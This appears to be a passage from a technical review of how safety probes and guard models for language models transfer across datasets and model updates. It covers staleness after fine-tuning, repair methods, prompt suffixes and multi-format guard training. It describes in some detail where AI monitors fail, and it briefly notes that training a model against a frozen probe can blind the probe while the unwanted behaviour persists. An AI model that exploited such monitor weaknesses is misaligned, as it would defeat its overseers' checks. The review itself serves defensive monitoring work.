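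Tsatsos found signs of such a shift. The same probes, at the same default threshold, flagged 29–42% of the alarming but harmless OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled models. The AUC on that test changed by no more than 0.042, so an operator who checked only the AUC would have approved an update that made false alarms on such prompts more common.

The probes were not good filters for these prompts before the update either. A classifier trained on the same XSTest prompts, but using only short character sequences, had an AUC of 0.640 on OR-Bench. The probes on the base models scored between 0.669 and 0.840, so for Llama-3.1-8B the hidden states added very little. The probes raised false alarms on at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. They evidently react in part to whether a prompt sounds harmful, and a successful transfer carries this weakness to the new model.

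Thresholds also failed to carry over between datasets when the model stayed the same. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19–34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. The labelled data used to check an update therefore has to resemble the filter's real traffic, or the operator may correct the threshold for the wrong population.

### Quantisation, fine-tuning and stale probes

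A probe is stale if it worked on the original model but no longer works well after an update. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested for staleness in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained linear probes on the final token at six layers, froze the probes, and tested them after 12 kinds of update.

Some of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Others used LoRA to fine-tune the model on general instructions, on refusing harmful requests, or on removing personal information from text. Duan tested LoRA both with its added matrices kept separate while the model runs and with them merged into the model's weights. The last kind of update, QLoRA, trains LoRA matrices on top of a quantised model.

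Counting each combination of model, probe task, update, layer and training sample separately gives 2,520 results.

| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, general | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights only | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
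| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation is designed to preserve the model's outputs, and it evidently preserved most of the information the probes use. Fine-tuning is not designed to preserve outputs. Merging the LoRA matrices into the model's weights or keeping them separate made almost no difference, so the damage came from the change in the weights, not from how the model was run.

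Tests by Bakker and Louizos don't show a consistent difference in how much QLoRA and LoRA degrade probes. On a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, probes lost 9–10 points of AUC after QLoRA and 8–10 after LoRA. On the 7-billion-parameter version, they lost 5–6 points after QLoRA and 5–8 after LoRA. Duan had earlier called QLoRA especially damaging, but the QLoRA average covers only fine-tuning on safety data, while the LoRA averages also include general-instruction and privacy data.

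The probe's task mattered as well. The next table gives medians over all 12 kinds of update, including quantisation.

| Task | AUC before | Change in AUC | Change in TPR at 1% FPR | AUC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
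| Harmful versus alarming (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

For harmful requests, the median loss in AUC was only 0.024, but TPR at 1% FPR fell by 10 points. As with typing errors, AUC understates losses at strict thresholds. The high-stakes examples are synthetic, so that row is weak evidence about real messages. Probes for personal information may have degraded most because they depend on fine details of the text and some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handle those details.

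Tsatsos and Duan both found that probes were mostly stable on XSTest. But Bakker and Louizos found losses of 5 to 10 points on the same dataset after fine-tuning Qwen models on as few as 256 examples of refusals. One likely reason for the difference is the choice of layer. Tsatsos picked the best layer for each probe and averaged over eight tokens, while Bakker and Louizos reported the average over six fixed layers, some of which gave weaker probes from the start. Their fine-tuning also directly targeted refusals. A good result on one dataset, or after one kind of fine-tuning, therefore doesn't show that a probe will stay stable after the next update.

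The amount of training also doesn't reliably predict how much damage a classifier will suffer. Distillation on 800,000 samples did less damage in Tsatsos's tests than fine-tuning on 256 examples did in Bakker and Louizos's. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tested successors trained only by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Their hidden states were almost identical to the base models', with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, and the AUC changed by at most 0.002.

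Fine-tuning can also ruin a guard model, even though its classifier is part of the model itself. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* describes guard models that were fine-tuned for specific domains on entirely harmless data. The refusal rate of one, Granite Guardian, fell from 85% to zero. A team that adapts a guard model therefore has to repeat its safety tests even if the new training data contain nothing harmful.

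Training a language model to lower a frozen probe's score is a special case because it can make the probe fail while the unwanted behaviour continues, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports.

Duan also trained models to predict which probes would degrade after an update, using only information available beforehand, such as the kind of update, the layer and the probe's original AUC. For kinds of update missing from their training data, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of averages. For an unseen language model, the advantage was only 0.03. A company with hundreds of probes could use such predictions to decide which to test first, but an operator with one filter is better off testing it directly.

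### Repair without labels

If an update has mostly turned the vectors, an operator can try to turn them back. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and the new model and fitted a map from the new vectors to the old ones. The frozen probe then reads the mapped vectors. The simplest way to fit such a map is to choose the matrix *A* that minimises

$$\sum_i\|A x'_i-x_i\|^2$$

where *x*ᵢ and *x'*ᵢ are the old and new vectors of prompt *i*. This needs no safety labels, because each prompt's old vector serves as the target for its new one.

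Applying the old head *w* to a mapped vector *Ax'* gives the score *w* · (*Ax'*) = (*A*ᵀ*w*) · *x'*, so the map and the old head together form a new linear head. With ordinary least squares, the operator can get the same weights without fitting the map, by regressing the old head's scores on the new vectors. For vectors of 3,584 numbers, this regression estimates 3,584 weights instead of the 12.8 million entries of a full matrix. Either fit should use more prompts than the vectors have coordinates, or else add a penalty on large weights.

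Duan tested 216 combinations of probe and update. 105 needed no repair, and a map fitted on pairs of old and new vectors repaired the other 111. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 in AUC, and the map brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Results were much worse when Duan shuffled the pairs or used a random rotation instead. In a separate test, refitting probes with labels recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so the updates had moved the information without erasing it.

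A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70, which is lenient for a safety filter. The recovered values are close to the originals, but they are the best results among the label-free methods, and Duan does not report TPR at a low FPR after repair. The method also reproduces the old head's mistakes, including any shortcut the head learned.

It also requires the operator to have old vectors for the same prompts, so a customer of an embedding service should store the vectors of a varied sample of texts before the supplier shuts the old model down.

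### Coordinates relative to anchors

Another approach is to describe each text by its distances to a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. Suppose an encoder produces two-dimensional vectors, with anchor 1 at 0 degrees, anchor 2 at 90 degrees and a new message at 30 degrees. The message is 30 degrees from anchor 1 and 60 degrees from anchor 2, so its anchor coordinates are (30, 60).

Suppose a new encoder rotates every embedding by 40 degrees. The message's ordinary coordinates change from (0.87, 0.50) to (0.34, 0.94), so a head trained on the old coordinates could misclassify it. The anchors move to 40 and 130 degrees and the message to 70, which leaves its anchor coordinates at (30, 60), so a head trained on anchor coordinates gives the same score. That head can also accept vectors of a different width, because the number of anchor coordinates depends only on the number of anchors.

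This works only if the new model keeps the relations between texts. If the message moves to 85 degrees while the anchors lie at 40 and 130, its coordinates become (45, 45), and the head may misclassify it.

Bakker and Louizos built probes of this type with 300 to 600 anchors. Their main version joins a text's hidden states from all layers into one vector before measuring the angles, so nobody has to choose matching layers in two models. To move a probe to a new model, the operator runs the unlabelled anchors through that model once.

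Ordinary probes don't work when moved between unrelated models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on one runs on the other without raising an error, but on trivia questions the transferred probes performed at chance. An operator who switches to an unrelated encoder should expect the same, even if the two encoders' vectors have the same width.

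Anchor probes transferred better but not reliably. In the safety test, they predicted whether a guard model would label the monitored model's own answer unsafe. On answers to BeaverTails prompts, the average AUC fell from 0.949 on the probe's original model to 0.864 after transfer within a group of six models. On ToxicChat, it fell from 0.875 to 0.836. These transfers used the source probe that had done best on the other models in the group.

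Results varied much more on models outside the group. GPT-OSS-20B had an AUC of 0.575 on BeaverTails and 0.669 on ToxicChat. The BeaverTails figure is very uncertain because the newer models gave unsafe answers to at most 4.8% of the prompts. Bakker and Louizos also found that TPR at 10% FPR fell more than AUC. They don't report results at 1% FPR, so a transferred anchor probe would need a new test before it could serve as a filter.

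The tests of updates within one model followed Duan's setup, with XSTest and two Qwen models. The table gives the change in AUC in points. The fine-tuned models were trained on 256 examples of refusals.

| Model and update | Ordinary probes | Anchors, one layer | Anchors, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, quantised to 4 bits | −3.6 | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| 3 billion, LoRA | −9.7 | −6.8 | −3.3 |
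| 3 billion, QLoRA | −9.3 | −7.4 | −4.2 |
| 7 billion, quantised to 4 bits | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| 7 billion, LoRA | −8.1 | −13.0 | −0.3 |
| 7 billion, QLoRA | −4.8 | −6.7 | −0.1 |

The six-layer version was much more stable than ordinary probes. The two-coordinate example probably doesn't explain why, because in these tests Bakker and Louizos compared the new model's hidden states with the anchors' old vectors, so the anchors did not move along with the messages. When they computed new vectors for the anchors, the six-layer probes did about as well in some cases and worse in others. For example, on the smaller model after LoRA on 512 examples, the loss grew from 3.6 to 6.5 points.

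Anchors on a single layer also did worse than ordinary probes on the 7-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning, so most of the benefit may come from joining six layers. Testing an ordinary probe on the same six layers would help separate the effect of the anchors from the effect of the extra layers, but the staleness tests don't include one. For now, the evidence that anchors help is stronger for moving a probe to a different model than for protecting it against fine-tuning.

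### What to do when the model changes

The evidence for retesting a classifier after every model update is stronger than the evidence for automatically retraining it. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining each time, while Duan recommends testing after every fine-tuning and repairing only the probes that fail. Refitting a head on stored training texts often takes little compute, but the new head can have new faults, so it needs the full set of tests on unfamiliar data. Sometimes the original training texts are unavailable, for example because a privacy rule required their deletion.

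Geometric measurements of a model's activations can't replace testing the classifier on the new model. The angle of rotation did not predict how well Tsatsos's probes worked. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) presents a scanner that detects changes to a model's safety training by measuring how clearly the model's activations separate harmful from harmless content. The scanner classified only 10 of 14 model configurations correctly.

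The operator needs a labelled set that resembles real traffic and was not used to train the head. It should include many harmless texts, because the FPR is small and hard to estimate. An FPR of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points with 1,000 harmless texts and about 0.2 with 10,000. Embedding the texts costs very little, so labelling is the main expense.

The update then takes six steps:

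1. Before the old model disappears, record its version and store its vectors and scores for the labelled set and for a larger unlabelled sample.
2. Run the labelled set through the new model, with the same task description, pooling and normalisation as in deployment.
3. Apply the old head and compare its AUC, TPR and FPR at the old threshold with the stored results.
4. Reset the threshold on half of the harmless texts to restore the intended FPR, then measure TPR and FPR on the rest of the set.
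5. If the training texts are available, fit a new head to their new vectors and test it in the same way.
6. Keep, recalibrate or refit, and save the test results with the new version number.

If the new vectors have a different width, the old head can't process them, and the operator goes straight to the fifth step. If the only change is quantisation, a smaller labelled set may be enough for a first check, since large losses were rare. Because both models process the same texts, the operator can compare the two decisions for each text, as in the tests for typing errors.

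| Result with the new model | Decision |
|---|---|
| TPR and FPR at the old threshold are still acceptable | Keep the head and threshold |
| FPR or TPR has moved, but TPR is acceptable after resetting the threshold | Keep the head and recalibrate |
| TPR stays too low after the reset, but a new head restores it | Refit the head, or try a label-free map if the training labels are gone |
| A new head also fails | Keep the old model for the filter if possible, or choose another encoder |

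Suppose a filter used to catch 90% of harmful texts at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). With the new model, it catches 97% at the old threshold but also flags 8% of harmless texts. After the operator resets the threshold to a 1% FPR, it catches 88%, while a newly fitted head catches 91% at the same FPR. Recalibration solves most of the problem, and whether the remaining three percentage points justify a new head depends on how serious the missed harm is and whether the new head also does better on datasets not used to fit it.

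Recalibrating the threshold takes few labels if harm is rare. An operator can score recent traffic with the new model and set the threshold to flag 1% of all messages. If one message in 1,000 is harmful and the filter catches 90% of those, the false positive rate is about 0.91%, close to the 1% target. If 3.4% of traffic is harmful, this method fails because harmful messages alone could fill the top 1%. It also doesn't estimate the true positive rate, so it can't replace the labelled test.

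If the filter's scores serve as probabilities, the operator has to correct them too. A common method fits two numbers, α and β, on labelled data:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha s+\beta)}}$$

where *s* is the old head's score on the new vector. As long as α is positive, the order of the texts and therefore the AUC stay the same. If the labelled set contains a larger share of harm than real traffic, the operator also has to rescale the odds.

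For filters that compare messages with stored examples, the operator also has to re-embed every stored example with the new model and choose a new similarity threshold.

An operator who can run both models for a while can keep acting on the old filter's decisions and only log the new filter's scores. The messages on which the two filters disagree are the most useful to label, because they show where the update would change what users experience. The operator still needs to label a random sample of the messages on which they agree, since both filters can make the same mistake.

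## Changes to training and readout that aim at better transfer

Refitting a head after a model update restores, at best, its earlier performance. A classifier that already failed on unseen datasets needs a different fix, which depends on the cause. The training data may lack some kind of text, the probe may read the hidden state at a position that represents the message poorly, the head may rely on shortcuts, or the encoder may barely represent the difference between safe and unsafe text. Changing where and how a probe reads the hidden state is usually the easiest fix to try, because it doesn't change the language model or the labelled data.

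### Asking for a classification before the probe reads

A last-token probe works better when it reads at the end of a short fixed text added after the user's message. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested what this text should contain. They wrote a series of suffixes, each adding one element, from an unrelated fact about the ocean to an instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign. The last suffix is 29 tokens long.

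They trained a logistic regression on the hidden state at the end of each suffix and tested it under LODO on 13 datasets. Nine of these contain harmful prompts, which they compared with one shared set of harmless prompts. The table shows the change in AUC relative to using no suffix, in points, averaged over the nine.

| Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
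| Instruction to read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Request for a decision, with no answer format | +2.14 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| Instruction to classify the grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
| Instruction to classify the length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Instruction to classify as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Instruction to classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

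With the real labels, AUC rose in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. It was about as high with the meaningless labels A and B, so David and Fomin attribute the gain to asking for a classification rather than to the criterion named in the request. The length suffix is an exception, since it also asks for a classification but made the probe on Llama worse.

The result on Qwen is weak. The real labels raised AUC on six of the nine datasets, but they beat the instruction to read carefully on only four. Qwen's AUC without a suffix was already about 0.94, which left less room for improvement. Qwen also ran in its thinking mode, unlike Llama, so any difference between their results could come from the model or the mode.

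At a strict threshold, the wording matters much more. Averaging the results for the nine datasets gives these TPRs at 1% FPR:

| Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 30.2% | 17.8% |
| Labels A and B | 22.5% | 34.4% | 35.3% |
| Malicious or benign | 50.5% | 34.7% | 42.0% |

On Llama, probes with the meaningless labels catch fewer harmful prompts than probes with no suffix, although their AUC is almost the same as with the real labels. Operators should therefore use the real labels. Even then, the probes miss an average of 49–65% of the harmful prompts from unseen sources, depending on the model, and they do much worse on some sources. On Mosscap, a set of attempts to extract a password, the real labels lowered Qwen's TPR from 14.9% to 0.5%.

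The suffix also helped probes that pool over all tokens, but most of the gain came from adding any text, and the request to classify made little difference. Across the three models, with two layers each and four kinds of pooling, the unrelated fact raised AUC by an average of 0.92 points, the instruction to read carefully by 1.18 and the real labels by 1.25. Pooling and a suffix worked better together than separately on Llama's last layer, where AUC was 0.897 for a single position without a suffix, 0.928 with attention pooling, 0.936 with the real-label suffix and 0.953 with both. These pooled results are AUCs, so they don't show how much the wording matters at 1% FPR.

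David and Fomin offer a geometric explanation. For each source of harmful prompts, they computed the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. On Gemma, the average cosine between these directions was 0.18 without a suffix, which is almost perpendicular, and 0.90 with a classification suffix. With the suffix, a direction learned from some sources also separated harmful prompts in another source from harmless ones. The explanation doesn't fit Llama. Its directions already transferred well without a suffix (AUC 0.93), but its probe gained the most from adding one.

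The suffix needs no new labels and adds little computation, but the developer has to retrain the probe on hidden states taken at the end of the suffix. All the tests used single-turn chat prompts, so the result may not hold for long conversations or records of tool use.

### Keeping the head from using the dataset's identity

If a probe relies partly on signs of a prompt's source, removing those signs might improve transfer. Fomin tried seven repairs based on this idea or on rebalancing the data, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B.

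Adversarial training adds a second classifier that tries to name the dataset from a set of learned features. The features and the harm classifier learn together to minimise

$$L_{\text{harm}}-\lambda L_{\text{dataset}}$$

where the two losses measure the errors of the harm classifier and the dataset classifier, and λ sets their balance. The loss falls when the features help to detect harm and when they mislead the dataset classifier.

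Subspace projection removes specific directions from the vectors. Fomin found the 16 directions that best identify the dataset and computed

$$x'=x-UU^{\top}x$$

where the columns of *U* are those directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. The head then trains on *x'*.

Sample reweighting changes how much each example counts in training. For every dataset to count equally, each of HarmBench's 400 prompts needs 25 times the weight of each of Dolly's 10,000. Class balancing gives harmful and harmless examples equal total weight. On Gemma, Fomin instead deleted 22 sparse-autoencoder features that the retention test had identified as shortcuts.

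| Repair | Change under LODO, in points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | +0.4 |
| Projecting out 16 dataset directions | −1.75 |
| Equal weight for each dataset | −1.0 |
| Milder weighting by the square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Equal weight for each category of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing within datasets | 0.0 |
| Class balancing overall | −0.1 |
| Deleting shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

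These seem to be changes in accuracy, so they are not directly comparable to the LODO gap of 8.4 points, which is in AUC. Still, a gain of 0.7 points is small for probes that mislabel about a fifth or more of unseen prompts.

Some of the small average changes combine large gains and losses on individual datasets. Projection raised accuracy on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Adversarial training helped on BIPIA and hurt on Mosscap. Fomin found no setting that both improved average accuracy and stayed stable across random seeds, but the tuning was not exhaustive, so a better setting may exist.

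These failures probably occurred because the signals of source and harm overlap, as already noted. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the 1.75-point loss came from removing the information in the dataset directions.

The 11 single-class datasets suggest a more basic problem, because each prompt's source determines its label. If adversarial training succeeded completely, the features would contain no information about which of these datasets a prompt came from, and therefore none about whether it was harmful. Reweighting can't solve this either, because changing the weights of prompts in an entirely harmful dataset doesn't add any harmless ones.

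The developer therefore first needs harmless texts in the format of the harmful ones, and harmful texts in the format of the harmless ones. Adversarial training could then compare only texts with the same label, so that hiding a text's source would not also hide whether it is harmful. Fomin did not test this version.

A more complex head did not help on Llama. Under LODO, a small neural network had an AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.912 for logistic regression on the same hidden states. A method that compares each prompt with the average harmful and harmless prompts had an accuracy of 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for logistic regression. This method reduced false alarms on the Enron emails from 17.4% to 7.3% but detected far fewer injections in emails, so it might suit an email filter whose main problem is false alarms.

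### Retraining the last layer and protecting pretrained features

These repairs build partly on two results from 2022, tested mostly on images. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson studied networks that had learned a shortcut, such as recognising water birds by the water behind them. The networks had often learned the birds' own features too, but the last layer gave the background too much weight. Retraining only that layer, on a small set with water birds and land birds on both backgrounds, corrected much of the error.

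The equivalent for a safety filter is to keep the encoder and fit a new head on harmful and harmless texts in each format. For example, a filter that classifies every email as harmless needs harmful emails in its new training set. Fomin's class balancing resembles this method because the probe is a last layer on frozen vectors, but most of the datasets lacked the necessary counterexamples. Its failure is therefore little evidence about whether last-layer retraining works with suitable data.

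Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues described a risk of training the encoder as well, in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They found that fine-tuning a whole model often gave better results on familiar data but worse results on unfamiliar data than training a head on frozen features. A simple linear model illustrates the cause. Let *Bx* be the features of input *x* and *v* the head, so the score is *s* = *v* · *Bx*. The gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to the encoder is

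$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial B}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}\,v\,x^{\top}$$

A training step on *x* changes the features of another input *z* in proportion to *x* · *z*. If *z* is perpendicular to all the training inputs, its features stay the same, but the head adapts to the training inputs' changed features and no longer matches those of *z*. To reduce this mismatch, Kumar and colleagues first train the head with the encoder frozen, then fine-tune both. The head then starts fine-tuning close to a good solution, so the encoder needs to change less.

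No known study since 2025 tests either remedy on a safety classifier. Fine-tuning also doesn't always harm transfer. After training on implicit hate speech, the fine-tuned version of NV-Embed did better than the frozen version on all three unfamiliar datasets that Cheremetiev and colleagues used. A developer who plans to fine-tune can compare the two-stage method with ordinary fine-tuning under LODO with little extra work.

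### Teaching an encoder about negation

If a newly trained head also fails on matched pairs, the encoder itself may need to change. Most work on this problem has focused on negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the encoder MPNet on examples written by GPT-3.5. For each original sentence, GPT-3.5 wrote two hedged versions, which add doubt with words such as "probably", and four negated versions, which use different constructions such as "not", "no", a prefix like "non-" or a word with the opposite meaning. Filtering left 31,000 originals, which gave 248,000 combinations of an original, a hedged version and a negated version.

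The training used a contrastive loss to move each original sentence closer to its hedged version and away from its negated one. This lowered the cosine similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39.

| Test | MPNet | After training |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR, search queries that differ in negation | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR, queries that exclude something | 69.3 | 73.1 |
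| Average of four negation tests | 32.1 | 54.2 |
| General tests: classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| General tests: clustering | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| General tests: retrieval | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| General tests: average of 56 datasets | 58.8 | 57.1 |

Each NevIR case has two queries and two documents, and an encoder passes only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries. Random guessing would pass 25% of cases, but MPNet passes 8.1%, probably because it tends to rank the same document first for both queries. The trained encoder does much better but still fails most cases.

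The overall average fell by only 1.7 points, but search fell by more than seven. A company that uses one encoder for both search and moderation may therefore need a separate copy for moderation. The higher classification score came largely from sentiment tasks, in which people often express dislike through negation. This gives some reason to expect that safety classifiers would benefit, but it doesn't test whether they do. When the team trained on negated examples without the hedged ones, the encoder handled negation about as well but lost more search performance.

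Truong and colleagues also used the examples to fine-tune Llama-3-8B. Its average score on the negation tests rose from 66.9 to 77.2, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4 to 67.1. Operators of activation probes should hesitate to retrain the language model they monitor this way, because doing so might improve monitoring but worsen the model's answers.

A cheaper method leaves the encoder unchanged and gives its dimensions different weights. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, uses a weighted cosine like the one in *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings*. Each training example consists of a text *T*, a paraphrase *P* and a negated version *N*. For normalised vectors, the contribution of dimension *k* to telling *P* from *N* is

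$$v_k=T_kP_k-T_kN_k$$

The method averages this over the training examples, rescales it and gives dimension *k* a weight proportional to exp(*a* × result). A larger *a* emphasizes negation more and general meaning less.

On simple negation, Cao's weights raised the average accuracy of eight encoders at picking a paraphrase over a negated sentence from 77.3% to 81.9%. The correlation between the encoders' similarity scores and human judgements fell by about one point. On a harder test that combines negation with opposite words, the same weights raised accuracy by only 2.4 points. When Cao learned new weights from 200 examples of that harder test, average accuracy rose from 59.2% to 73.7%. The weights can therefore be learned from a few hundred examples, but they transfer poorly from one form of negation to another.

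This method can help a filter that compares cosines, but it adds little to a trained linear head. If the adapter multiplies dimension *k* by *c*ₖ and the head then gives it the weight *h*ₖ, the score is

$$\sum_k h_k(c_k e_k)=\sum_k (h_kc_k)e_k$$

so a head on the original vector could produce the same scores with the weights *h*ₖ*c*ₖ. The adapter can still affect which weights training finds, because most training methods penalise large weights, but it gives the head no new information.

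Neither study tests whether a safety classifier makes fewer errors on unfamiliar text after the change. Better embedding geometry is not enough evidence that it would, since reducing crowding in a retriever's embeddings did not consistently make the retriever more stable under edits. A developer who tries either method needs negated requests with checked safety labels. After contrastive training, the encoder may separate "attack him" from "don't attack him", but a new head can learn which one is harmful only from labelled data.

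### Showing a guard model the same case in several formats

A guard model may detect a harmful request in a chat message but miss it in the record of a software agent's actions. To address this, *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the training data, presenting each of 1,000 cases from public safety datasets in several formats: a prompt, an answer, a conversation, a record of one agent's actions and a record of several agents working together. A language model wrote the conversations and agent records.

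They then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters, with two losses added to ordinary training. A contrastive loss moves different versions of the same case together if they have the same label. A calibration loss compares the model's confidence on one version with the probability it gives the correct label on the others, and penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence.

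The tests used three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or rules. ATBench contains agent records in a different format from the training data. In PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, the task is to decide whether behaviour violates a policy supplied with the text. The table shows F1 from 0 to 100. The last column gives the average expected calibration error, which measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of predictions with similar confidence.

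| Training | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard model | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 43.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on all formats | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 32.8 |
| With contrastive loss | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 30.0 |
| With contrastive and calibration losses | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 7.9 |

Average F1 rose by 45 points, 32 of which came from ordinary fine-tuning on the new data. A developer could therefore start with that fine-tuning and add the contrastive loss later. The calibration loss hardly changed F1 when used with the contrastive loss, but it made the confidence scores much more useful for choosing which cases to send to a reviewer. Under the study's deferral rule, the model could classify 73–78% of cases without review when trained with the calibration loss, compared with 34–42% when trained without it.

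F1 may exaggerate how much the model improved at telling safe cases from unsafe ones. The original model missed nearly all the unsafe cases in two benchmarks, which is why its scores there were very low, and lowering the threshold alone might have raised those scores considerably. If half of the cases in a benchmark are unsafe, a model that flags everything has an F1 of 67, about the same as UniGuard's scores on ATBench and PolicyGuardBench. The main results don't include AUC or false-positive rates, which would show whether F1 exaggerates the improvement.

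Specialised models also remain better in their own areas. PolicyGuard-4B scored 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench but only 7.1 on ATBench, while UniGuard scored at least 64 on all three benchmarks. Fine-tuning did little damage to familiar uses, lowering UniGuard's average F1 by only 0.35 points across eight tests with ordinary prompts and answers. Pham and colleagues do not claim that UniGuard can handle new subjects of harm, and their synthetic agent records may be simpler than real ones.

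### Dividing the work among specialised guard models

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes RouteGuard, a system in which a language model called the router first identifies which of five areas, such as cybersecurity or physical harm, a conversation might involve. The router then passes the conversation to a small guard model specialised in each area it identified. If it finds no risk, none of the guard models runs.

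GuardZoo, the collection built to train and test the system, contains 32,460 texts from nine public datasets, with one shared list of 15 harm categories. Three commercial language models labelled every text, and people decided the 12,327 cases where the models disagreed. The other 62% kept the models' unanimous labels, so mistakes that all three models made could remain.

They trained on seven sources and held out two, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset. The category scores measure how well each system identified the kinds of harm in unsafe texts. The macro score weights every category equally, while the micro score pools all decisions. All numbers are percentages.

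| System | Accuracy | F1 for unsafe texts | Macro category F1 | Micro category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-8B | 81.5 | 36.9 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| Fine-tuned LlamaGuard3-8B | 84.8 | 66.1 | 28.9 | 46.4 |
| RouteGuard-4B | 86.8 | 66.1 | 31.0 | 53.1 |
| RouteGuard-8B | 87.1 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 53.0 |

RouteGuard was clearly better at naming the kind of harm, but almost equal to LlamaGuard3-8B in F1 for unsafe texts. The equal F1 scores hide a difference in the errors. Accuracy and F1 together determine the share of all texts that a system correctly flags:

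$$\frac{TP}{N}=\frac{F_1\,(1-\text{accuracy})}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

where *TP* is the number of correct flags and *N* the number of texts. For the 6,663 held-out texts, this gives about 850 correct flags for RouteGuard-8B and 990 for LlamaGuard3-8B. RouteGuard therefore missed about 140 more unsafe texts but raised about 300 fewer false alarms. A comparison at the same FPR would be needed to tell which detects harm better.

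The comparison with Qwen3Guard is more favourable, since RouteGuard's router and specialised models started from models in that family. RouteGuard-8B flagged more than twice as many unsafe texts as the fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-8B. On familiar sources, their F1 scores were 91.5 and 91.3, so a random split would have hidden the difference.

The structure also makes it easier to cover a new kind of harm. The developer trains one new specialised model, leaves the others unchanged and updates the router on a sample of data from all areas. When Mo and colleagues added areas one at a time, this preserved category performance better than repeatedly fine-tuning a single guard model. But the operator has to maintain a router and five specialised models, and a harmful text that the router classifies as safe reaches none of them.

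### Matching the repair to the diagnosis

As with the choice of layer, the developer should choose the repair in an inner round of LODO or keep at least one source untouched for a final test. The final comparison needs results for each dataset at the intended FPR, because several of these repairs improve performance on some sources and make it much worse on others.

| Diagnosis | Repair | Evidence | Cost |
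|---|---|---|---|
| A single-position probe transfers poorly | Add a suffix that asks for a malicious or benign label | David and Fomin: TPR at 1% FPR on unseen datasets rose by 20 points on Llama, 24 on Gemma and 5 on Qwen | 29 extra tokens and a retrained probe |
| The head uses signs of the dataset | Adversarial training, projection or reweighting | Fomin: changes from −1.75 to +0.7 points under LODO | Little computation, but no reliable gain |
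| The head uses a shortcut, and a new head works on matched pairs | Retrain the head on both classes in each format | Success on images, but no known test on safety classifiers | New labels for the missing combinations |
| A cosine filter ignores negation | Reweight the dimensions | Cao: gains of 2 to 15 points on a hard negation test, with no safety test | A few hundred examples and slightly worse general similarity |
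| A new head also fails on negated pairs | Contrastive training of the encoder | Truong and colleagues: average on negation tests rose from 32 to 54, with no safety test | Synthetic data, a new head and worse search |
| A guard model fails on new formats | Train on the same cases in several formats | Pham and colleagues: average F1 rose from 24 to 69 on unfamiliar formats and policies | Rewriting 1,000 cases and fine-tuning |
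| A guard model confuses kinds of harm or needs new ones | Use a router and specialised models | Mo and colleagues: micro category F1 of 53, against 46 for the best single model, with equal F1 for unsafe texts | Several models to train and maintain |

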